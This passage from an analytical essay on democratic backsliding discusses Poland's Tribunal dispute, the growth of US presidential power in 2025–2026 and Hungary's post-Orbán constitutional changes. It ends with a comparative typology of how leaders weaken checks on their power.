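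On 26 November a disciplinary court formed by the new leadership suspended Święczkowski for 12 months. He rejects the decision and calls the judges "robed usurpers" (Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice*, 2026). Korwin-Piotrowska told Euronews in early December that the Tribunal would now clear 1,200 cases, starting with the oldest (Euronews' *Πολωνικό Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο*, 2026). Nawrocki and PiS believe she holds no office, so they have as much reason to ignore those rulings as Tusk had to ignore Święczkowski's. The next parliamentary election is due in 2027.

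## The United States in 2025 and 2026, where presidential power grew without new laws

Poland's Law and Justice party could not amend the constitution, so it passed ordinary statutes. Neither party in the United States has nearly enough support to amend the Constitution, which takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. But Donald Trump, who returned to the presidency in January 2025, has hardly needed new statutes. He has claimed that existing law, or the Constitution itself, already gave him the powers he wanted. He has issued executive orders (instructions to the federal government that need no vote), declared emergencies, withheld money that Congress had appropriated, and dismissed officials whom statutes protected from removal. His Republican Party controlled both houses of Congress and rarely objected.

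Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders in 2025, more than Trump signed in all four years of his first term. Congress passed 49 laws that year, almost all on minor matters. One exception was a very large tax and spending act that contained much of Trump's domestic programme, so the number of laws understates how much Congress legislated, but not how closely it followed the president.

V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in more than a century. Its measure of judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. On a scale of 0 to 4, experts' rating of how likely Congress is to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025.

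The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Most of the drop came in Trump's first year back, when the country went from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy. Orbán took more than four years to bring about a decline of this size in Hungary, and Erdoğan took about a decade in Turkey.

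### Withheld spending

The Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated, but is less clear about whether a president must spend all of it. Refusing to spend appropriated money is called impoundment. Richard Nixon impounded money on a large scale in the early 1970s, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may hold the money for 45 days while it considers the request. If Congress does not pass a law approving the cancellation, the president must release the money.

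Trump and his budget director, Russell Vought, regard the act as unconstitutional. They argue that an appropriation sets a ceiling, and that deciding how much to spend below it is part of executing the law. The argument has some appeal when an agency can do its job for less, but it is much weaker when the president dislikes the job. He could then cancel any programme, and Congress could not override him with a two-thirds vote as it can when he vetoes a bill. According to Nord and colleagues, the administration repeatedly cancelled or redirected funds on its own authority in 2025, and it ended more than 90 percent of the contracts of USAID, the foreign aid agency.

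The 1974 act also leaves a gap at the end of the financial year, on 30 September, when much federal money expires. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so the money would expire before the 45 days were up, whether or not Congress voted. He could have asked earlier, as he had with the $9 billion that Congress agreed to cancel that July. Aid groups sued, and on 26 September the Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion, saying that the act probably barred their suit. The act gives the power to sue to the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office. Hungary's government created a similar problem when it abolished the petition that let anyone challenge a law, which left the rules in place but kept people with a reason to enforce them out of court.

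### The power to dismiss officials

Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a president. Under unitary executive theory, this means all of that power, so the president must control everyone who exercises any of it. The theory matters most for independent agencies, which regulate areas such as competition, labour relations and energy. Congress put these agencies under boards whose members a president could remove only for a reason such as neglect of duty.

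The Supreme Court has changed its position on such protections over a century:

| Year | Case | Official | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | *Myers* | Postmaster | The president may dismiss him without the Senate's consent |
| 1935 | *Humphrey's Executor* | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member | Congress may require a reason for dismissal |
| 1988 | *Morrison* | Independent prosecutor | Congress may protect a junior officer with limited duties |
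| 2020 | *Seila Law* | Head of the consumer finance agency | Congress may not protect an agency's single head |
| 2026 | *Slaughter* | FTC member | Congress may not protect her; *Humphrey's Executor* overruled |
| 2026 | *Cook* | Federal Reserve governor | She keeps her post while her case continues |

Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials after taking office, including Rebecca Slaughter of the FTC in March 2025. The 1935 precedent concerned the same agency and the same clause of the law, so the lower courts ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order, took the case, and ruled 6–3 for Trump on 29 June 2026.

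*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, sets out the majority's reasoning. In 1935 the Court had held that the FTC was outside the president's control because its powers were partly legislative and partly judicial. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the name of the United States. He reasoned that this power belongs to the president, so officials who use it must answer to him, which requires that he be able to dismiss them. Roberts also relied on history, especially the First Congress, which he said recognized the president's removal power when it created the first departments in 1789.

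Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution has no clause on dismissal, that its drafters never debated the subject, and that Congress has been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also questioned the majority's exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In *Cook*, decided the same day, the court kept a governor in office whom Trump had tried to fire over alleged mortgage fraud. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the 5–4 decision as a narrow ruling on her right to answer the accusation first. But the majority treated the Federal Reserve's protection as valid because of its distinct history. If the text of Article II decides the matter for the FTC, it is hard to see why history should exempt the central bank, which also regulates private companies.

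The decision gave the president control over the agencies' powers as well as their personnel. Congress had delegated wide powers to these agencies on the understanding that they would be independent, and the court ended that independence without removing the powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, worried about this and noted that Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take the powers back. Congress can still slow the agencies down with ordinary procedural rules, such as a minimum number of members for any decision, but a president could veto that law too.

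Several questions remain open, including whether the president can directly dismiss lower officials whom an agency head appoints, and what protection the civil service keeps. The administration has not waited for answers, and more than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025 through layoffs and voluntary exits. Trump also fired the inspectors general, who audit departments from within and report to Congress, at 17 or more agencies. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law required.

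### Tariffs by another route

The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, and Congress has delegated parts of that power in several statutes. In 2025 Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which does not mention tariffs but lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over the trade deficit, which the country had run for decades, and imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from almost every trading partner. No earlier president had used the act to impose tariffs.

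On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, again by six to three but with a different majority, that the act authorizes no tariffs. Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, both Trump appointees, joined Roberts and the three liberal justices in the majority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the court found that "regulate" does not normally include taxing, and that the government could not name another statute in which it did. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that tariffs are an ordinary way to regulate imports and that an appeals court had read the same words in an older statute to allow them two years before Congress reused the wording.

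After the ruling, the government had to refund importers, and revenue from import taxes dropped to $22 billion in March from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025, Wiseman (2026) reports in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*. The government is still fighting the trade court's order to refund everyone who paid, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. But the tariffs had been in force for about a year by the time of the ruling, because the lower courts had paused their own decisions against them during the appeal.

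Trump then imposed a 10 percent global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs for 150 days without a vote in Congress. The trade court ruled against this tariff too, and the government appealed (Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*). The tariff expired on 24 July, and new duties took effect that day under Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair trade practices and sets no 150-day limit. The new duties are 10 or 12.5 percent, with exceptions, on 60 trading partners that supply about 99.4 percent of US imports (Morgan Lewis' *US administration rebuilds global tariff program under Section 301*, 2026). The government's stated reason was that these partners had failed to ban goods made with forced labour, or to enforce their bans.

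The court had ruled on one statute, and Roberts cited Section 301 in his own opinion as an example of Congress delegating tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits. A president who loses under one law and then uses another that does mention tariffs is obeying the ruling. Nord and colleagues, writing after the first replacement, therefore oversimplify when they say that Trump had in effect circumvented the court.

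The Section 301 tariffs are easier to criticize as a pretext because the government reached similar findings about 60 economies at once, just as the old tariff was due to expire. Isabelle Glimcher, a labour researcher at New York University, pointed out in PBS's *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* that the duties penalize countries for what they import instead of what they make. She also said that the threat of tariffs had pushed several countries, including India, towards import bans, so the stated purpose was not entirely empty. In September small importers told the trade court that the government had not properly established its forced-labour cases, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026).

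### Critics, universities and law firms

V-Dem's score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, nearly as steeply as its score for Congress. Trump sued *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* over their reporting, the White House began choosing which reporters could cover him, and the Defense Department told journalists to publish only authorized information. The government also made federal funding for universities depend on changes to their diversity programmes and handling of protests, and several universities settled to get their money back. Orbán's government had used state advertising against newspapers in much the same way, but the largest American news organizations do not depend on the government for their income.

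Trump also issued executive orders against law firms that had represented his opponents. Four firms sued and won, each before a different federal judge, and the government appealed. Other large firms had made deals with the White House instead. Courts can protect only those who bring a case, which is one reason a score for judicial constraints can stay high while people who don't sue change their behaviour.

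By early 2026, the administration's opponents had filed more than 600 lawsuits. The government complied with many of the rulings against it, including the one on tariffs, but Nord and colleagues report that it refused to follow some lower-court orders and filed misconduct complaints against judges. On his first day back in office, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

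### An unaccountable bureaucracy or a captured state

Trump's defenders see an elected president taking charge of a government that voters no longer controlled. Lucas and O'Neil (2026), in *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*, say the 1935 precedent shielded officials from being fired, even by the president. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, notes that the ruling gives the same power to every president, including future Democrats. Voters don't elect FTC commissioners, but those who dislike the commission's rules can punish a president who controls it.

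The courts also give this reading some support. Trump did not enlarge the Supreme Court or lower its retirement age, as leaders did elsewhere. He appointed three of its nine justices in his first term, when seats fell vacant, and two of those three voted against his tariffs. Nord and colleagues call unitary executive theory a "fringe" doctrine, but that description no longer fits well now that six justices have adopted its central claim about dismissals. The other three justices think the six are wrong, but that would not by itself mean that anyone had captured them.

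The defence works less well outside the regulatory agencies. Inspectors general don't set policy; their job is to tell Congress and the public what the executive would prefer to hide. If the president can fire them without giving reasons, voters learn less about the person they are supposed to hold accountable. The defence is also weaker for withheld spending, because Congress is elected too, and a president who overrides its budget replaces an elected body's decision with his own.

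Critics rely heavily on the speed of the decline. V-Dem calls it the most rapid executive aggrandizement in modern history, but its chart compares the United States with only five countries: Hungary, India, Russia, Serbia and Turkey. The chart omits El Salvador, although V-Dem likens the fall there between 2019 and 2021 to that of a military coup in the same report. The American decline is still among the fastest, and it started from a high level, in a country with old institutions. Experts may also score a government they follow daily in the news more harshly than a distant one, which would affect any index of this kind.

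The 2025 score may also be too high. V-Dem rates the quality of elections only in the years they are held, so the American score still reflected the 2024 vote, which the report judged free and fair. That kept the index from falling further. In the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* (2026), Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, calls the 2026 midterms "a critical test".

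### The midterm elections of November 2026

The states run American elections, and the president has no formal part in them. In March 2025 Trump signed an order requiring proof of citizenship from people registering to vote, but federal courts blocked that requirement. The Justice Department demanded voter lists from nearly every state and sued 24 that refused. The FBI searched an election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, where Trump had tried to overturn his defeat in 2020. He also pressed Republican states to redraw their congressional districts early, and Democrats responded by redrawing some of their own. Republicans held the House by 218 seats to 214 at the time. In *Autocracy 2025* (2026), Re: Russia expected the redistricting contest to test both sides' willingness to accept the result.

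On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate (Miller, *Balance of power latest*, 2026). In the spring Re: Russia had expected Republicans to keep the Senate. Trump called the outcome a "giant step back in history" (CBS News, *2026 midterm election live updates*, 2026). The result is strong evidence that the president did not control the national vote, but weaker evidence about how the election was conducted in particular places, since a party can win nationally despite unfair maps or obstacles to registration in some states.

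When the new Congress takes office in January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon officials and demand documents, the kind of oversight that fell furthest in V-Dem's ratings. The Senate will be able to reject Trump's nominees for courts and agencies, and either house can refuse to pass the budget he wants. But a new law on tariffs, impoundment or the agencies would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Until his term ends in January 2029, Trump can keep using the powers he claimed without Congress unless a court stops him.

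## Hungary since April 2026, where an entrenched government lost and its successor began to rebuild

Hungary replaced its whole government in a single election on 12 April 2026, whereas the American vote that November changed Congress and left the president in place. Orbán's Fidesz lost to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar that had never before contested a national parliamentary election. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) gives Tisza 53.2 percent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needs to amend the constitution. Fidesz took 38.6 percent and 52 seats, and the far-right party Mi Hazánk won the other six.

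### An electoral bonus that changed hands

Tisza owes its supermajority to electoral rules that Fidesz wrote. In 2022 Fidesz won 67.8 percent of the seats with 54.1 percent of the list vote, and in 2026 Tisza won 70.9 percent of the seats with 53.2 percent. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, calls the second result a mirror image of the first.

The formula favours whichever party wins most of the districts, and Fidesz had done so by winning in the countryside. Magyar, a Budapest lawyer, had belonged to Fidesz for about twenty years and knew how its system worked. Scheppele recounts that Magyar spent most of two years in the countryside, sometimes speaking in six or eight villages a day, because Orbán-controlled media gave him no airtime. On election night Tisza led in 93 of the 106 districts, whereas Fidesz had won 88 in 2022. Scheppele expected the uncounted votes, many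 of them from abroad, to cost Tisza a seat or two, but its total rose from 138 seats to 141.

Fidesz's obstacles to alliances, such as the higher threshold for joint lists, did not affect Tisza, which ran alone.

The election was still unfair. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026) quotes the head of one observer mission as saying that candidates could campaign freely but that the rules did not give them a fair basis. The ruling party had used government messaging to amplify its campaign, and it benefited from the removal of spending limits and from extra public money for parliamentary groups. ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026* (2026) adds that only the president of the national election commission could propose its decisions. Such advantages can save a government that is slightly behind, but they did not make up Fidesz's deficit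 of almost 15 points.

### Why Orbán lost

Magyar became known through a scandal over a presidential pardon. In February 2024 President Katalin Novák resigned because she had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child sexual abuse at a state home. Magyar's former wife, who had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, left politics. Magyar then publicly broke with Fidesz and accused its leaders of corruption. Parliament replaced Novák with Tamás Sulyok, the president of the Constitutional Court.

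The economy had given voters reasons to be angry before that. Prices rose by more than 25 percent in the year to January 2023, the fastest rate in the EU, and the economy barely grew afterwards. But hardship alone had not turned enough voters against Orbán by June 2024, when the worst of the inflation was over and Fidesz beat Tisza by 45 percent to 30 in the European Parliament election.

The EU had withheld money from Hungary since December 2022 over corruption, judicial independence and rights violations. The freeze did not stop Orbán from spending before the vote. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, reports that the budget deficit was heading for 6.8 percent of GDP, compared with the 5 percent the government had projected. The freeze probably helped Magyar more by letting him promise to get the money released, a promise Orbán could not credibly make.

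Turnout rose from about 70 percent to a record 79.56 percent, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). About 700,000 more people cast a valid list vote than in 2022, while Fidesz lost about 600,000 votes. If Fidesz had kept those votes, it would have had about 48 percent even at the higher turnout, and probably another majority. New voters alone therefore cannot explain the result, and many former Fidesz voters must have switched or stayed at home.

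The opposition had also changed. In 2022 the six-party alliance lost many of Jobbik's voters to Fidesz. In 2026 the parties that won no seats together took less than 3 percent of the list vote. Voters on the left backed Magyar because they wanted Orbán out, and his centre-right views made it easier for Fidesz voters to switch. The causes coincided, so the result cannot show how much each contributed. But a single challenger acceptable to both groups best explains why anger at the government produced a landslide in 2026 and not before.

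### The first laws and the eight-year limit

*Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), by the Polish research centre OSW, calls the change of government Hungary's most significant political shift since 2010. The new government's first bill ended the state of danger under which Orbán had ruled by decree. The bill ran to sixty pages because cancelling every decree at once would have left gaps in the law. The government also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had set up to investigate people supposedly under foreign influence and which had investigated Magyar.

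In June parliament amended the constitution to limit prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts past service, so it bars Orbán, and it will also apply to Magyar (Bayer 2026, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*). Orbán had already decided not to take his seat in parliament, but Fidesz kept him as its leader.

The officials to whom Fidesz had given long terms were a harder problem. Many of them could remain in office after Magyar's own term ends in 2030. He called on Sulyok, the constitutional judges, the prosecutor general, the president of the Kúria (the supreme court) and the head of the Media Council to resign, and gave Sulyok until 31 May. They refused.

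### The removal of Sulyok and Polt

On 29 May, before the government had published any amendment against him, Sulyok asked the Venice Commission whether a country could remove an indirectly elected president without finding that he had broken the law (Sulyok 2026, *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law*). He also asked Hungary's Constitutional Court whether a constitutional amendment could end an official's term. On 19 June seven of the court's judges asked to withdraw from the case because of a conflict of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda.

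The government published its draft on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. On 2 July a delegation from the Venice Commission visited Budapest. Magyar said the delegation had not criticized the amendment, according to Telex's *Venice Commission delegation voiced no criticism of constitutional amendment to remove President* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission President concludes visit to Hungary* (2026) says only that the talks covered the timing of the vote, in view of Sulyok's pending request. Without waiting for an answer, Parliament adopted the 17th Amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz and the Christian Democrats absent in protest, as New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports.

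The amendment ended the president's term the day after it took effect. Parliament then chose a successor, who may serve until a new constitution takes effect, but for no more than five years. OSW calls the amendment the most far-reaching constitutional reform since 2011.

The amendment also brought back a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended the terms of four of the 15 on 1 September. One was the court's president, Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz. Scheppele writes that Polt never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle in his 15 years as prosecutor general. He became president of the court in 2025, and his term would have run until 2037.

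Other parts of the amendment gave powers back to the court. It can again review tax and budget laws, and its judges again elect their own president. Judges also gained a say in choosing the heads of the Kúria and the National Judicial Office, because the president of the republic must now pick from at most three candidates whom the judiciary recommends.

The Venice Commission first planned to treat Sulyok's request as urgent, but then postponed it to October. The Hungarian government meanwhile asked it to cover questions about the new constitution as well. According to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, the Commission had issued no opinion by 27 November and planned to adopt one at its session of 11 and 12 December, five months after the vote. An opinion criticizing the removal would come too late to prevent it, but could still influence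 how parliament treats the remaining officials.

### Broadcasters and European money

Magyar called Orbán's media a "factory of lies" and promised to suspend public news until a professional team could run it. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary’s New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* reports that he temporarily shut down the state news media. In late November an audit of the public broadcaster found repeated abuses and political influence.

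The private outlets that had supported Fidesz began to change without any new law. The most popular channel, TV2, dismissed its news director after the election and stopped broadcasting news for a time. One businessman close to Orbán offered to give his media companies to the state. Many other outlets cut staff because state advertising had funded them. Fidesz had captured these outlets through their owners and income, so its hold on them weakened as soon as it lost control of the budget. But a government that accepted such gifts would itself own a large part of the press.

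At the end of May the EU agreed to release €16.4 billion of the money it had withheld. In return, Hungary must reform its institutions to prevent corruption and restore judicial independence. To receive the money for universities, it must take them back from the private foundations to which Orbán's government had transferred them. Magyar also pledged that Hungary would join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which can investigate the misuse of EU funds.

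For more than three years, the conditions won only some partial concessions from Orbán. They worked quickly with Magyar because he had promised most of the same reforms to voters and badly needed the money. They may also restrain him, since the EU can stop paying if his government captures the courts too. But they concern corruption, courts and universities, and give the EU little influence over who becomes president or who may stand for parliament.

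The money also gave the government a reason to hurry. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) list access to it among the purposes of the June and July amendments. The three are lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which had opposed Orbán's changes to the courts. They support much of the July amendment but argue that five days of consultation were far too few for a change to the constitution.

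### Plans for a new constitution

On 4 December the government published a bill on how to write a new constitution, and it is taking comments until 15 January. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, sets out who would nominate the 40 members of an advisory body:

| Who nominates | Members |
|---|---|
| The governing party's group in parliament | 10 |
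| Opposition groups in parliament | 6 |
| Parties without seats | 4 |
| Civil organizations that work on the rule of law | 7 |
| The bar association, the judges' council and the prosecutor general | 3 |
| Law faculties and research institutions | 10 |

Magyar expects the work to take about a year and to end in a referendum, which Orbán never held on the Fundamental Law. Bódog (2026) points out in *A Miniszterelnökség szerint tudják tartani az ígéretet* that voters may reject the new text.

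*Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) reports that the political scientist Gábor Török sees deliberate self-restraint in the bill, under which the governing party names only a quarter of the body. But Török adds that the body will decide nothing and that the government will write the final text. The real limits on the government are therefore the referendum and the attention the body can attract if the government ignores it. The current constitution requires neither, since Tisza has enough seats to adopt a new text alone.

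### The dilemma of restoration

In Poland, Tusk's coalition lacked the votes to remove officials from the captured institutions, which blocked its main reforms. Magyar had the votes to do this in Hungary, but it meant ending officials' terms by constitutional amendment, as Fidesz had done after 2010.

Scheppele argues that leaving Orbán's appointees in place posed a concrete danger. Her main example is the Budget Council, whose three members' terms end in 2029, 2031 and 2034. Two of them could veto a budget, which would give President Sulyok grounds to call a new election. The council has not tried this. The plan depended on a president willing to cooperate, so replacing Sulyok removed the threat even though the council's members stayed.

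Scheppele argued that insisting on strict legality now, when it mainly benefits Fidesz's appointees, could mean giving up the rule of law in the long run. She also proposed a method that would not require removing anyone. EU law takes precedence over national law, so the government could set aside a presidential veto or court ruling that prevented Hungary from carrying out its EU obligations. This would protect reforms of the judiciary or the universities, but not reforms on subjects outside the EU treaties. She expected Sulyok and the Constitutional Court to block the most important laws. But the judges' withdrawal kept the court from ruling on Sulyok's question, and the amendment passed a few weeks later.

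Sadurski is more doubtful. He accepts that Orbán did great damage, but thinks Magyar has chosen to "fight fire with fire" by using Fidesz's supermajority methods against it. He objects that the size of Tisza's majority misrepresents what voters wanted, since a little over half of them supported the party. Orbán claimed the same kind of mandate in 2010 with a similar share of the vote.

Tisza's mandate differed from Fidesz's 2010 mandate in two ways. Tisza's manifesto announced that it would end Sulyok's term and write a new constitution, whereas Fidesz had announced no such plan. Tisza also won more votes than any party in Hungary's democratic history. These facts support removing Sulyok better than they support measures the manifesto did not mention.

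Jaraczewski argues that the Polish judges' oath is largely ceremonial. If he is right, Poland can seat the judges its parliament elected without new rules. That would be a more cautious course, and a government has a stronger case when it can apply existing rules than when it must rewrite them. Hungary's new government did not have this option against Sulyok, who had been lawfully elected to a term that ran until 2029 and could be impeached only on proof that he had intentionally broken the law.

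Fidesz and its Christian Democrat allies called the July vote a "black day for democracy". The Christian Democrats' leader in parliament, Bence Rétvári, said it showed that one sentence could remove a president at any time, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). Orbán posted a picture of Magyar with the caption "Hungarian democracy: 1990-2026". Fidesz and the Christian Democrats had used the same method to end András Baka's term as president of the Supreme Court. That weakens their standing to complain, but it does not rebut Rétvári's point, because the next party with two thirds of the seats can cite both precedents.

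The constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defends the removal in *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), arguing that Sulyok had shown he was not a neutral head of state. In April 2025 he signed without comment an amendment that let a minister suspend the Hungarian citizenship of some dual nationals and prepared the ground for a ban on the Budapest Pride march. He saw a need for limits on amendments only when his own job was at stake. That is a good reason to doubt his motives, but the presidency would also have checked a government with better intentions than Orbán's. Chronowski also cites the Fidesz clauses that ended the terms of Baka and the data protection commissioner. Those are awkward precedents, because European courts later ruled that Hungary had acted unlawfully in both cases.

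### Rules that would survive a defeat

In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele says the real test of democracy is the next election. One way to apply this idea before the vote is to ask whether Tisza would still accept each new rule if it lost. A rule that would protect Tisza in opposition and limit it in government is probably a repair, while one that mainly limits its present opponents may be a new capture.

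| Measure | Whom it limits |
|---|---|
| Eight years for prime ministers | Orbán at once; Magyar from 2034 at the earliest |
| Twelve years for members of parliament | Long-serving opposition members at the next election; members who first entered in 2026 from 2038 |
| End of the president's term | Sulyok; later presidents only if another supermajority copies it |
| Retirement at 70 for constitutional judges | Four judges whom Fidesz elected; later, every judge whom Tisza elects |
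| Court review of budgets and taxes | The Tisza government at once |
| Fewer cardinal laws | Tisza, whose policies a later government could change by simple majority |

The last two measures pass easily. They give Tisza's opponents more power than they had in July, and Fidesz would not have adopted them when it governed. The twelve-year limit does worst. It formally applies to everyone, but few members of Tisza, a new party, have served long. Fazekas and colleagues call it the most problematic provision of the amendment because it was introduced without any debate and will mainly affect the opposition at the next election. It also has little to do with repairing captured institutions.

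The retirement age is a general rule, but age has nothing to do with how Fidesz chose its judges. Fazekas and colleagues would have removed every constitutional judge whom a single party had nominated and elected, more than four in all. That would have been harsher, but its stated reason would have matched its real one. They also wanted new rules to give the opposition a real part in choosing successors without letting it simply block them. The amendment included no such rules, so Tisza can fill the four seats alone. Fidesz had filled more than twice as many within three years, but more judges' terms will end before 2030.

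The government took the opposite approach with the president of the Kúria and left his removal to judges. Politicians have suggested that parliament could dismiss him if two thirds of the judges who vote ask for it. Fazekas and colleagues warn that he could then stay in office even if most judges voted against him. They would have preferred to end his term with a single constitutional amendment, arguing that Fidesz had changed the law to make him eligible.

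A rule limits the people who wrote it only if they cannot easily repeal it. The four-fifths clause of the 1990s did not stop Orbán, because two thirds of parliament could delete it. If the new constitution again lets one party with two thirds of the seats change it, its protections will depend on how easily a party can win that many seats.

That makes the election law the most important part of the plan. A Tisza representative said in July that the party wanted a more proportional system to prevent any single party from gaining a constitutional majority, according to HNonline's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). On 4 December Magyar said that the election and party finance laws would certainly have to change, and that the next election would take place under the new rules. If seats had been allocated in proportion to the list vote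 in April, Tisza would have won about 109, enough to govern but 24 short of the number needed to remove Sulyok.

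## What the cases share and where they differ

Leaders in Hungary, Venezuela, Turkey, Poland and the United States used different legal means to weaken the checks on their power, depending largely on how many votes they had. Orbán had enough to replace the constitution, Chávez used a referendum to bypass a Congress he did not control, and Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS), with a bare majority, passed ordinary statutes.

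| Country | Legal route | Majority needed | First check to fall | Time taken | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | New constitution and cardinal laws | Two thirds of parliament | Constitutional Court, from 2010 | About three years to capture the court | Orbán lost in April 2026; his successor is rebuilding the checks |
| Venezuela | Referendum, then a constituent assembly | Half of those voting | Congress, August 1999 | Under a year to a new constitution and a new top court | US forces seized Maduro in January 2026; his vice-president governs without an election date |
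| Turkey | Two constitutional referendums, with emergency decrees between them | Three fifths of parliament, then half of those voting | Judicial council, from 2010 | Seven years to an executive presidency | Erdoğan governs; his main rival is in prison |
| Poland | Ordinary statutes | Half of the lower house, plus the president's signature | Constitutional Tribunal, 2015–16 | A little over a year to capture the Tribunal | PiS lost in 2023; two camps claim to lead the Tribunal |
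| United States | Executive orders, emergency declarations, dismissals | None | Oversight by Congress, 2025 | About a year for most of the decline | Trump governs; Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 |

Four of the five governments moved early against the top court or the body that appoints judges. They enlarged it, changed how its members were chosen, or ended its members' terms. The exception is the United States, where the Supreme Court kept its members and rules, while the majority in Congress stopped using powers that Congress still has.

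The other steps follow a less consistent order. In Turkey the pressure on newspaper owners began in 2008, two years before the referendum on the courts. Fidesz rewrote the election law in 2011, while the Constitutional Court was still ruling against it. Chávez's first success was a voting rule that favoured his candidates. PiS left the electoral system largely alone.

### Majorities and routes

The link between votes and method is the basis of a typology by Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*. They chose 15 countries that had backslid: five that later recovered at least partly, five where democracy had worsened but survived, and five that had become autocracies. The middle group turned out to be unstable, as several of its countries either recovered or got much worse. The 15 countries followed four routes:

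| Pathway | When it happens | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative capture | The leader has a disciplined party that controls the legislature | Hungary, India, Moldova, Poland, Serbia, Turkey |
| Plebiscitary override | A popular president lacks a legislative majority and appeals directly to voters | Ecuador, Venezuela |
| Executive power grab | A president has neither the seats to pass laws nor the support to win a referendum | Brazil, Malawi, Tunisia |
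| Elite collusion | Several weak parties share offices and protect one another | Benin, Guatemala, Indonesia, Nicaragua |

The first three routes lead to executive aggrandizement, and the fourth sometimes does. Leaders also switch routes. Once Chávez had a new constitution, he won a majority in the new legislature and worked through it. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, closed parliament in 2021 and later held a referendum on a new constitution.

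Riedl and colleagues built the categories from these 15 countries, so a good fit is expected. The United States was not in the sample and fits less well. Trump used tools that Riedl and colleagues list under the executive power grab, such as decrees and loyal appointees in independent agencies. But they say a president who takes this route generally lacks control of the legislature, and Trump's party held both houses. Trump needed only for Congress not to object, and a narrow majority may be large enough to ensure that even when it is too small to pass contested laws.

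Haggard and Kaufman also give the legislature a central role in *Backsliding*, which draws on case studies of 16 countries. They exclude coups and self-coups and describe three steps. First, polarization divides people over identity as well as policy, which weakens the political centre and helps autocratic candidates win office. The winner then gains control of the legislature, which can rewrite the laws on courts and approve loyal appointees. Finally, the leader concentrates power gradually, with each measure making the next one easier. Because these measures are legally ambiguous and often popular, the public may not recognize the pattern until it is too late to respond. Haggard and Kaufman conclude that control of the legislature is not sufficient for concentrating power but "certainly appears necessary".

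All 16 countries backslid. The sample can test whether a condition is necessary for backsliding, since one country that backslid without it would refute the claim. It cannot show how much polarization raises the risk, because it includes no polarized countries that avoided backsliding.

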